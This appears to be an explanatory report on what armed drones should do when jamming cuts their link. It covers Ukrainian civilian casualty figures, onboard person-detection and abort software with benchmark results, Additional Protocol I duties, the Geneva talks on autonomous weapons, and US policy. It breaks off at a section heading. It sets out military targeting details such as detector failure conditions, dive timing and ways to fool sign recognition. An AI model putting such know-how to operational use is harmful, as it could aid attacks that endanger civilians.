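A better picture does not guarantee a better judgement, though. In November 2015, Americans watching a building in Ramadi saw somebody drag an "unknown heavy object" inside. A review after the strike found that the object was a person of small stature, consistent with a child. The law article also describes how targeting staff read ordinary behaviour as confirmation of a threat they already believed in. A pilot who is sure he has marked a military truck may see the hay as camouflage.

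Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if new information means the law of war would require the attacker to cancel it. A second drone with a working link might show the crew a family walking up to the truck, but the crew could not relay the warning to the attacking drone. Only that drone's own software could still abort the attack, if it could recognise the danger.

### Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine

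In October 2026, the latest month with figures available, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). They caused 19% of all the civilian casualties the mission verified, slightly more than glide bombs. In early December the mission said it would soon release verified figures for November (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

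Casualties were lower in October than in the summer. In June, short-range drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588, then the highest monthly total of the war, according to the June edition from OHCHR, the UN human rights office. July 2026 was worse, with 111 killed and 710 injured, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that the mission had counted 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries from such drones in more than three years up to April 2025. July 2026 alone had more than a quarter as many casualties.

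A temporary local ceasefire in the Oleshky area may explain part of the drop in casualties by October. The mission links the ceasefire to lower casualties in the Kherson region, where many of the June casualties had occurred. So the drop is not good evidence that drones had become better at avoiding civilians.

These totals include deliberate attacks and do not separate out strikes by drones that had lost their link. UN News reports that drones have hit public transport and clearly marked ambulances. Civilians who fled the front line told the mission that they felt hunted while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs, according to a July press release from the United Nations in Ukraine (2026). A pilot needs a working video feed to chase a cyclist, so jamming may protect the victim in such attacks.

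The count is also least complete where many of Ukraine's drones with target lock operate. In October, the mission verified 12 civilian deaths and 18 injuries from all weapons in occupied territory. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries there, but the mission could not check the vast majority of those claims because it has no access to the territory. The true number may lie between the two counts, or outside them if either omits real cases or includes invented ones.

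Investigators would need to know whether and when the link failed in each strike, and what the operator had marked, to isolate the effect of link loss. They might learn from wreckage what software the drone carried, but they would usually have to get the time of the failure from the crew's recordings. Armies have little incentive to hand those over after a strike that killed civilians.

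## Can the drone detect people near the target and break off?

A strike drone that loses its control link could sometimes detect people near the target and break off, but not dependably. Software can detect people in pictures from small drones, but in published tests it missed many of them, especially in poor light or when they kept still in ordinary clothes. Even when the software detects someone, a fast drone might be too close to turn away. The software also cannot tell from appearance alone whether somebody is a civilian.

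### Software that can stop an attack but not start one

Under this proposal, a person chooses the target and the software can only call off the attack. If the drone would otherwise continue, a false alarm means the army loses a strike, while a person the software fails to detect is in the same danger as they would be without it. Neither mistake makes the drone attack something that nobody chose.

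Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an early system similar to this, called the "ethical governor". *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) places it between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. The governor turns sensor and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". It checks these against a list of prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the mission's own rules, and a list of obligations to attack. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders.

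The researchers tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, an aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

These trials showed that the rules worked as written, but did not test whether a camera could recognise a convoy or a taxi, because the researchers assumed that accurate identification would become possible. Besides stopping attacks, the governor can choose the weapon and the release point. The US Army Research Office funded the work, but Arkin told Hyman, writing for Communications of the ACM, that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project. He could not say whether the Pentagon meant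 to use it.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a simpler device, which they called "minimally-just". A person orders the strike, and the weapon aborts it if it detects something protected that the planners did not expect in the target area. Their list covers symbols such as the red cross, the known locations of protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. They argued that a few fixed prohibitions leave less room for error than software meant to reason about everything the law permits. The article reports no test of the concept.

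Even a perfect sign detector would not help a family in an ordinary minibus that pulls up behind the target. To protect them, the drone would have to react to any person or vehicle that arrived after the operator's last look.

### Noticing a change, finding a person, judging who it is

Detecting a change is the easiest of these tasks. The software compares the area around the target with a picture stored when the operator marked the target. It doesn't have to recognise what is new, so it could react to the minibus even if nobody inside is visible. But everything in the picture grows and shifts as the drone approaches, so the software first has to line up the two views. It may still mistake a moving shadow or a dust cloud for an arrival. It would also miss anyone who was already there when the operator marked the target.

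Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a strike drone. The nearest evidence comes from anomaly detectors, which look for anything that does not fit its surroundings. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) cites a study of pictures from a police search, taken about 300 metres above a forest, in which fewer than 3.5% of the detectors' alerts were correct. A strike drone would probably do better, because a road seen from lower down should be easier to search and a drone that has stored an earlier picture has more information.

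Detecting a person is harder, because the software has to tell people apart from rocks, posts and animals when each is a few pixels tall.

Telling a civilian from a fighter is a different kind of problem because the answer depends on legal status. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that combatants are lawful targets unless they are out of action. A soldier lying wounded is therefore protected, but from above may look identical to one waiting in ambush, who is not. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that fighters may not wear uniforms, which makes the distinction very hard even for people. Civilians can also wear camouflage jackets. A sharper camera would show more uniforms and white flags, but it could not show what someone was doing an hour earlier.

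A drone that breaks off for everybody doesn't have to tell civilians from soldiers. But it also breaks off for soldiers, and a military truck usually has some nearby. This would happen less often if the drone reacted only to people who arrive after the operator's last look, although some of them would still be soldiers.

### How well software finds people from the air

Much of the public evidence comes from search and rescue. Two commonly used daylight datasets are HERIDAL, with high-altitude photographs of wilderness, and SARD, with lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on both in *AegisBench*. Venkat and Anjali used HERIDAL, the thermal image dataset HIT-UAV, and their own drone video.

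| Pictures | Viewing height | Conditions | People found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | Lower altitude | Clear daylight | 88–89% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| HERIDAL | High altitude | Clear daylight | 75–79% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| HERIDAL | High altitude | Daylight, locations absent from training | 45% | Venkat and Anjali |
| HIT-UAV (thermal) | High altitude | Recordings kept out of training | 54.5% | Venkat and Anjali |
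| Own video | 117 metres | One person walking, in red | Up to 92%* | Venkat and Anjali |
| Own video | 60–117 metres | One person keeping still, ordinary clothes | 0–7.5%* | Venkat and Anjali |

*These figures use an easier standard. They count a person as found if he or she is among the software's 16 best guesses.

The two HERIDAL results differ partly because the researchers used different detectors, picture sizes and scoring rules. Venkat and Anjali also tested only on places the detector had never seen, which is what a strike drone would normally face. Their 45% came with 0.87 false detections per picture. They raised it to 54% by having a larger model on the ground re-examine parts of each picture, but a jammed drone could not send those parts.

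The result for still people is the most worrying for a strike drone, because someone unloading a truck or waiting for a bus may hardly move. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among the best guesses in up to 100% of samples from 90 metres. These percentages are rough because the video shows only one or two people at one site.

A detection setting that works at one height can fail at another, which is a problem for a drone that dives. The setting that did best on the walker at 117 metres produced guesses that included him in only 4% of samples at nine metres. A strike drone would pass through that range within seconds, so it would probably have to change settings on the way down.

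Poor light was worse. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened their test pictures to imitate a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. On 300 real night pictures, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures showed city streets, unlike anything in that detector's training, so darkness may not be the only cause of the misses. Heavy simulated smoke cut the share of people found to between 15% and 41%, and heavy dust to between 5% and 16%. An earlier strike on the same road could produce both smoke and dust.

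Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the software gives no warning of these failures. It reports nothing whether the street is empty or too dark for it to detect anyone, so "no people detected" is weak evidence unless conditions are known to be good. They suggest measuring the light on board, which is cheap. A crew could use that reading to decide not to rely on the detector at dusk.

Thermal cameras do not need daylight, but in summer the ground can be as warm as a person. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,988 thermal pictures from rescue services' drones, in which many people were only about ten pixels tall. The best detector scored 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed people and false alarms. Ten human viewers, half of them with no experience, generally did better,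 but they had ten seconds for each picture, while the software took about three milliseconds.

Detecting people in real operations can be harder than in any of these tests. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, analysed 18,759 images from the search for a missing hiker in Japan. One of their detectors had found 84% of the people in HERIDAL, according to Venkat and Anjali, but in this search it produced no useful lead and missed members of the search team. Detectors have improved since 2023, but none of the newer results above comes from a drone diving at a target.

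### What a detector would do in 100 link losses

As an illustration, suppose a type of drone loses its link in 100 attacks, and civilians are near the target in 5 of them. The detector notices the civilians in 80% of those 5 attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other 95.

| | Drone breaks off | Drone continues |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians near the target (5) | 4 | 1 |
| No civilians near the target (95) | 9.5 | 85.5 |

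The detector cuts the number of attacks that endanger civilians from 5 to 1, but it also stops 9.5 attacks needlessly. Only about 30% of its break-offs are correct, because it wrongly breaks off in one out of ten empty streets, and empty streets are far more common than streets with civilians.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the target and the place. A crew can usually attack a parked supply truck again, but may get only one chance at a rocket launcher that is about to fire. If civilians were near the target in only 1 case in 100, as on an empty road, the detector would stop about 12 attacks needlessly for each one it was right to stop. If civilians were there in 30 cases in 100, it would be right to stop 24 attacks, would stop 7 needlessly, and would miss the civilians in 6 cases. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that Arkin's governor could be a "choke" on legitimate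 attacks, which is a fair worry on an empty road but much less of one in a town.

An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic. At 45%, the detector would correctly stop 2.25 attacks and miss 2.75. The published figures are for single pictures, but a drone takes many, which gives it more chances to detect the same person and more chances of a false alarm. Software can reduce false alarms by waiting until a detection appears in several pictures. When Venkat and Anjali combined successive thermal pictures, false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per picture, with no clear gain in the share of people found. On a strike drone, waiting also leaves less time to turn away.

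### Misuse of protected signs and of civilians

An opponent could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. This is perfidy, the crime of feigning protected status to deceive an enemy, and Galliott and Scholz expect some fighters to try it. They propose that the weapon react only to signs the planners did not expect. If planners see the cross beforehand, they can ask the Red Cross whether it is genuine and, if it isn't, attack anyway.

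That works for a sign painted on a depot last week, but less well for a sheet that a driver unrolls when he hears a drone, because nobody can check the sheet once the link is gone. The attacker would still lose only one strike to the trick. Medical workers might suffer more in the long run, if crews who had been fooled several times stopped respecting the sign.

Somebody could also try to fool the software with changes that wouldn't fool a person. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which marks resembling wear made software read stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. Another team found that a different kind of software, which first locates signs within a whole scene, recognised all of the altered signs correctly. Somebody might use similar marks to hide a real red cross from a drone, but it is unclear how well this would work as the drone's distance and angle change.

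If a drone breaks off for any person, soldiers could protect a truck by standing around it or parking it beside occupied houses. The crew can see the houses before marking the truck, and should decide then whether to attack. If the software reacts only to newcomers, people who were there from the start don't protect the truck. But soldiers who guess that the link is down could still protect it by walking up to it.

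### Crews that take less care

Crews may accept riskier attacks if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Bode and Watts warn about uncritical trust in automated systems, and crews would be more prone to it because they seldom learn what the detector missed.

In the illustrative example, the detector misses 20% of the cases with civilians. If crews trusted it enough to attack in busier places, where civilians were near the target 25 times in 100, it would miss 5 of those cases. That is as many as were endangered without a detector, so the benefit would be gone. The obvious remedy is to approve each attack as if the drone had no detector, and to treat any break-off as a bonus. Commanders could check whether crews do this by comparing the places they attack before and after getting the software. No such comparison seems to be public.

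### Breaking off too late

A late break-off may bring the drone down on the people it was meant to spare. Suppose the software can detect a person only when they are at least ten pixels tall in the image, about the size in many of Büttner and colleagues' pictures. With the camera assumed in the earlier examples, an adult reaches that height at about 85 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second is then just over four seconds from impact, and a Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour is about one and a half seconds away. If pulling away takes two seconds, the slower drone has about two seconds to detect the person and confirm the detection, while the Hornet would hit before it could pull away, even if it detected the person immediately.

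A camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would double the distance at which the drone can detect people. A narrower lens would too, but it would show less of the street. Designers could also set a point after which the drone no longer breaks off. This would prevent the worst late swerves, but the drone would continue its strike even if it detected someone after that point. A drone that turns away in time still needs a safe place to come down.

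If the target is a moving truck, the protected locations on Galliott and Scholz's list may be more useful than person detection. A drone that can estimate its position even when satellite navigation is jammed could break off before the truck enters a town, but the crew would have to mark the town's edge before launch.

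## What do the law of war and weapons policy require after the link is lost?

The law of war does not prescribe what a drone should do by default when its control link fails, and it does not forbid the drone to fly on. Most of the attacker's duties apply before the link is lost. Planners must choose the weapon, target and timing knowing that the link may fail, and they must call off the attack if they learn in time that it would be unlawful. A drone that can pick a new target for itself is much harder to use lawfully near civilians. Diplomats have drafted special rules for such weapons, but the drafts are not binding.

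### What Article 57 asks of an attacker

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds both Russia and Ukraine. Its Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take, and four of them bear directly on link loss:

- Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
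- They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality.
- An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (October 2025, reissued with small changes that December), defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

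Proportionality is judged by the harm planners expect rather than the harm that results. According to the ICRC, they must count all reasonably foreseeable civilian harm when they decide on the attack. Ordinary vehicles at the front now carry jammers, so losing the link is foreseeable, and a crew's estimate of the harm should include the chance that the pilot will not be able to watch until impact. In the earlier example of a quiet village street, the chance that somebody would arrive too late for a wave-off was 1.3% with a working link and 3.9% if the link failed ten seconds before impact. A crew that loses its link in half of such attacks should plan with the average, 2.6%, which is twice the figure for a working link.

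No percentage by itself makes an attack lawful or unlawful. Planners have to compare the risk with what the attack would achieve. A rocket launcher about to fire justifies more risk than a parked supply truck. Article 57 also covers the choice between targets. If two trucks offer a similar military advantage, but one is on an open road and the other is about to enter a town, the crew should attack the one on the open road.

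### When nobody can see the target

A gunner cannot stop an artillery shell after firing it, and armies do not treat shells as unlawful for that reason. If a child runs towards the target while the shell is in the air, the gunner has not broken the duty to cancel an attack. On one reading of Article 57, a drone crew that has lost its link is in the same position, because the duty applies when a reason to cancel becomes apparent, and a pilot whose screen shows only noise cannot see one.

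This reading is convincing for the last few seconds before a drone hits a parked truck, but less so for a chase. The gunner knows roughly where the shell will land and can check that place before firing. A drone that needs 90 seconds to catch a moving truck may strike more than a kilometre from anything the pilot saw, so the crew has far more to check in advance.

The comparison with a shell also does not fully excuse the crew. Under Article 57, the duty to cancel an attack can arise from a warning by an observer or a second drone, as well as from what the pilot sees in his own video. The crew cannot be at fault for failing to act on a warning while no order can reach the attacking drone. But if the link comes back for a moment and the drone still has room to turn, the duty applies again. If several drones are attacking the same convoy, the crew also has to call off the ones whose links still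 work.

A pilot who had a picture but did not look at it has a much weaker excuse. The ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to gather information before the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A pilot running five drones might answer that he could not watch every screen, but whoever in his unit gave him five drones also had to consider precautions.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can call off

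The other reading of Article 57 focuses on that earlier decision. If a crew could have used a weapon that lets a person intervene, choosing one that does not is a decision about precautions, and it may be the wrong one. The ICRC takes this view of autonomous weapons. It says that using one cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon, and that the rules "may require" the attacker to choose a different weapon if it would allow human intervention and so reduce civilian harm.

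The ICRC's paper covers weapons that select their own targets, not those that lock onto a target chosen beforehand. But the duty to choose weapons carefully applies to every kind of weapon, so the argument should carry over to a drone with target lock. The paper also argues that instructions commanders issue before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun. This point applies even more directly, because a link-loss default is such an instruction. Setting a careful default therefore does not allow a crew to stop watching while the link works.

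How much this reading demands depends on what else the crew could have used. Within about ten kilometres of the launch point, a fibre-optic drone might reach the same truck and let the pilot order a wave-off until impact. A crew attacking a road 100 kilometres behind the front does not have that option. Even near the front, a unit may have ten fibre-optic drones and forty with target lock. Article 57 can hardly require it to use a fibre-optic drone for every attack, but the unit could keep them for targets near houses and use target lock in open country. That would limit its operations only slightly, so it is probably feasible in the legal sense.

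A weapon that nobody can call off may still be the more careful choice. In a hypothetical case, a unit could destroy a truck with about ten unguided shells, each with a 1% chance of hurting a civilian, or with one drone locked onto it that has a 4% chance. Together, the shells would have a nearly 10% chance of hurting a civilian. Being able to call off an attack matters because it can reduce the expected harm, and the crew has to compare the expected harm of the weapons it has.

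The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because the comparison with a shell concerns what a crew must do after losing the link, while the argument about choosing weapons concerns what it must do before launch. A crew may therefore break no duty after the link is lost but have already broken one by choosing that weapon. The remaining dispute is over how much military advantage an attacker must give up to keep a person able to intervene. "Feasible" allows for military considerations, so a crew with few drones and little time has a better argument for using target lock than one that simply found it more convenient.

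### If the drone may attack something else

A crew that allows its drone to find a new target also risks violating the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective. A pilot who marks one truck has directed the attack at that truck. If the drone loses it and picks another vehicle, nobody has checked whether the other vehicle is military.

In a paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC describes a similar case, in which an army activates such a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier in an area where the army could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes as well. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack. It also warns that a weapon meant for soldiers' utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

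Trucks are also difficult because their legal status can depend on how they are used. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but an ordinary vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is one only because of that use, and it may lose that status when the use ends. A camera can recognise the shape of a truck, but not who is using it or why. A crew that lets its drone accept any truck after losing the marked one is therefore deciding in advance that vehicles it has never seen are military objectives.

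The law treats an accidental switch of target differently. If two similar trucks cross and the lock jumps from one to the other, the crew did not mean to attack the second truck, and the equipment failure alone would not make the attack indiscriminate. But the ICRC says that users of any guided weapon need to understand how its guidance works and how enemy countermeasures, such as smoke or false satellite signals, affect it. In the earlier invented example, a drone that accepted every match after its target disappeared would attack the wrong vehicle 20 times in 100. A commander who knew of such a failure rate and used the drone on a road full of civilian traffic could not call the result an unforeseeable accident.

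### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Türkiye and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but the ICRC regards its main precautions as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. Some of these three states are more cautious. In September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye said it would accept an expert report on autonomous weapons only if it was understood that each "must" in the report reflected duties a state already had. It added that accepting those passages did not mean it recognised them as settled customary law.

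At the same session, the United States objected to wording that implied the whole law of war applies in the same way to every technology, because some weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, have special rules. But it accepted that the rules governing attacks apply whatever technology the attacker uses, according to the United Nations transcript. A state that holds this view cannot claim that those rules stop applying when software takes over the steering.

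Since both Russia and Ukraine have ratified the Protocol, this dispute matters less for their war than for other armies that adopt similar drones.

### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC thinks existing law is not enough and wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long, how widely and how often each weapon could strike.

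The ICRC's most relevant proposal on link loss is that people should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, as far as feasible. Where this isn't feasible, the ICRC says the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. It also calls for a back-up that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which the army launched it. The older rules for mines similarly require two safeguards.

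The proposal does not specify which event should trigger the mechanism. If the mechanism substitutes for human intervention, it should arguably act as soon as people can no longer intervene, so the drone could not continue its attack after losing the link. But a drone still flying at the truck its pilot marked is still serving its original purpose, and on that view the mechanism would need to act only after a miss or a loss of lock. The choice makes a large practical difference because a drone that self-destructs whenever a jammer interrupts the link would fail in most of the attacks for which armies bought target lock.

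This uncertainty would not affect a drone that can only follow a marked truck, because the ICRC's definition excludes autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target. For a drone that can choose a replacement target, the limits on targets and places would matter more than the self-destruct mechanism. A treaty along these lines would prohibit such a drone from searching for borrowed civilian trucks on a public road, whatever it is set to do when the link is lost.

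### The Geneva drafts

States have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the rules on mines. A Group of Governmental Experts drafts texts by consensus, so a single state can block one.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, included a provision that states should make sure people can switch LAWS off "in a timely manner and/or" build in a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. The word "should" makes this weaker than the ICRC's proposal, and "and/or" weakens it further. A state could comply by building a drone whose only safeguard is the ability to receive an abort order by radio, which jamming would block.

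A stricter reader could argue that if an army expects to lose the link in most attacks, its drones can't be deactivated "in a timely manner", so they need one of the other mechanisms. But a state that disagreed could point to the word "or". Replacing "and/or" with "and" would settle the matter, although the drone would still need a suitable trigger and a safe place to come down.

Other measures in the December draft might restrict a drone more effectively after link loss. The draft says states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Switching to another truck would seem to be a significant change if the parameters specify one truck, but would not be if they specify "trucks on this road". Türkiye later stated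 for the record that it read the matching paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. The protection therefore depends heavily on how narrowly somebody writes the parameters before launch.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report for characterising lethal autonomous weapons systems, affirming the need for human control and judgement, and restricting systems that cannot comply with the law. It also says Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text.

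The December draft is an unreliable guide to what the states accepted. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before adoption. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

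The experts asked the convention's review conference, due in November 2026, to endorse their work and to decide by consensus how to continue it. Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that more open-ended discussion would not settle anything. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Russia wanted the experts to keep talking but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and the majority cannot overrule it because decisions require consensus. Even a mandate to negotiate would give drone crews no new duties until states had agreed on a protocol and accepted it as binding.

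### Does a drone locked on one truck count as LAWS?

The Geneva characterisation does not cover a drone that, after losing its link, can only follow a truck that a person has chosen. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, but it excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets.

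The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records examples that Norway gave the delegates. An enemy vehicle with a particular number plate would be a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out each tank. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, and neither would "enemy vehicles" in general.

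Delegates argued over whether it was enough for people to choose the target. An earlier proposal would have required people to also determine "the moment of engagement". Norway and Britain preferred the broader "circumstances" of the engagement, and the United States suggested the timing of the attack. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine in advance what the weather or the enemy will do. Israel wanted no addition because it thought the essential question was who chose the target. China objected that people have used weapons that wait for a trigger since the First World War, and that a test based on timing would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

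This argument matters for link loss because a pilot who marks a truck 450 metres away has chosen the target but, if the truck drives off, not where or when the drone will hit it. If the exception required him to determine the circumstances, a long chase might count as the use of LAWS while an attack on a parked truck would not. On the last day of the talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood paragraph 25. His statement depended on who had determined the targets and did not mention timing or circumstances, which favours treating both attacks alike.

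According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also said that the exception does not apply if people give a weapon a class of targets and the weapon determines which of them to attack. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter.

A drone that can switch from a lost truck to another of the same kind therefore probably counts as LAWS, because it has the capability and nobody has determined the second target. A government could argue that the exception should still cover an attack in which the drone keeps following the marked truck and never uses its ability to find another. That is plausible for a single successful attack, but it would mean that nobody could classify the weapon until the flight was over, which fits badly with the chair's insistence on capability.

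According to public accounts, the Hornet's software can select targets, but some Ukrainian units require a person to approve them. That policy changes how crews use the drone, not what it can do. If the policy also stops the drone from choosing another target after it loses its link, there is a good case that the exception applies. Approval of the first target does not cover a replacement that the drone chooses itself.

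The label has limited legal effect for now, since Article 57 applies to all weapons, but it would determine which drones a future protocol covers. For that reason the ICRC (2026), commenting on the July draft, called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive applies to American forces and Pentagon agencies, according to the text reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not bind Ukrainian units that fly American-designed drones, but it is one of the few public national policies detailed enough to compare with a link-loss default.

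The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that this category includes certain "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person has identified. A drone that follows one marked truck after losing its link fits the description well.

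The first version of the Pentagon's directive, issued in 2012, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and attack new targets if communications failed. It still allowed a drone to finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected, so designers could make continuing the attack the default.

As another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises it, the directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time that matches the intentions of its commander and operator, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask, so it must break off when that time runs out, but not merely because the link is lost. If the crew expected the drone to hit a truck within twenty seconds, it may continue for those twenty seconds, but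 it should break off if the truck drives away and the chase lasts ninety. Somebody therefore has to set the time limit before launch.

The table applies all three definitions to a drone after link loss. The results are inferences, because no official body seems to have classified these drones.

| What the drone can do | Geneva, paragraph 25 | ICRC definition | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only the marked truck | Not LAWS | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
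| Choose any vehicle in one marked convoy | Not LAWS | Unclear | Semi-autonomous |
| Choose another truck of the same kind if it loses the marked one | Probably LAWS | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Search an area for listed kinds of object, with no marked target | LAWS | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The ICRC and the Geneva chair both define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. The definitions agree fairly well, but the convoy is unclear under the ICRC's because a person chose the group and the software chooses the vehicle. Sari (2026), a legal study of how autonomous weapons select targets, also presents these definitions together.

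### Russian and Ukrainian policy

Russia and Ukraine have each said that people should keep control of weapons, but neither position is a published rule on link loss. Russia told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war and that each state should decide what form that control takes, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia could then argue that programming a drone before launch counts as control, even for a Molniya with no antenna.

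There is a reported Ukrainian ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, and the First Corps Azov requires a person to make the final decision. As publicly described, neither rule settles whether an approval ends when the drone loses its target. An army could settle this with one sentence in its orders.

### Who is responsible for the strike?

The state that launched the drone remains responsible for the strike after the link is jammed. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. Choosing to launch the drone is one of those acts, even if enemy jamming explains why nobody called it off.

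States broadly agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 states this and applies it to the whole life of a weapon. At the September session, the United States proposed a small change that would keep attention on whoever used the weapon. The draft prohibited making civilians "the object of an attack by" LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate objected that weapons are not persons and do not attack anyone, and suggested "by means of" instead.

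Deciding which person is at fault is harder, because makers, units and pilots each determine part of what the drone does. Suppose a technician updates a drone so that it searches for a new target after loss of lock, and nobody tells the pilot. The pilot marks a military truck on a road with civilian traffic, and the drone loses lock and hits a minibus. His decision was reasonable given how he thought the drone would behave. The fault lies mainly with whoever changed the drone or failed to tell him, though a pilot who never asks what his drone does after link loss may share it.

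Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Careless planning may therefore breach the law of war and make the state responsible without making anyone a war criminal. A commander who keeps using a lost-link default after several strikes on civilian vehicles would find it harder to claim that he did not know it would cause such harm.

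States have a chance to catch such problems before an attack. Article 36 of the Protocol requires them to review whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that they must repeat the review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects. The technician's update would be such a modification, and fitting a target-lock module to a drone that had none very likely would be too. Ukrainian units modify their own Hornets and combine modules from different makers, so fully reviewing every version separately is difficult. Reviewing each permitted combination of drone, software and default would be more manageable, provided that units did not then change the software themselves.

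After a strike, investigators need to find out what the drone did and why. Pakistan told the experts that accountability and effective investigation are impossible if people cannot trace and explain a weapon's behaviour. Russia objected that similar wording in the draft used undefined terms. It also wanted to delete a separate paragraph requiring states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, which it saw as interference in domestic affairs. Explaining a drone's behaviour is especially hard after link loss, because the pilot's recording stops when the video does and the explosion usually destroys any record on board. Investigators can most easily recover what the crew wrote down or recorded before the link failed: which object the pilot marked, when he marked it, which software the drone carried and what its default was.

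## Should a jammed drone continue, self-destruct, drop or divert?

The best default depends on the situation. If the target is parked on an empty road and only seconds remain, continuing may put civilians at no more risk than breaking off, because a drone that breaks off still has to come down somewhere and the crew will probably attack again. In a village, or when a moving target could reach one, diverting is usually safer if the drone can do it. A default that ends every jammed attack also gives the enemy more reason to jam.

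### The case for always continuing

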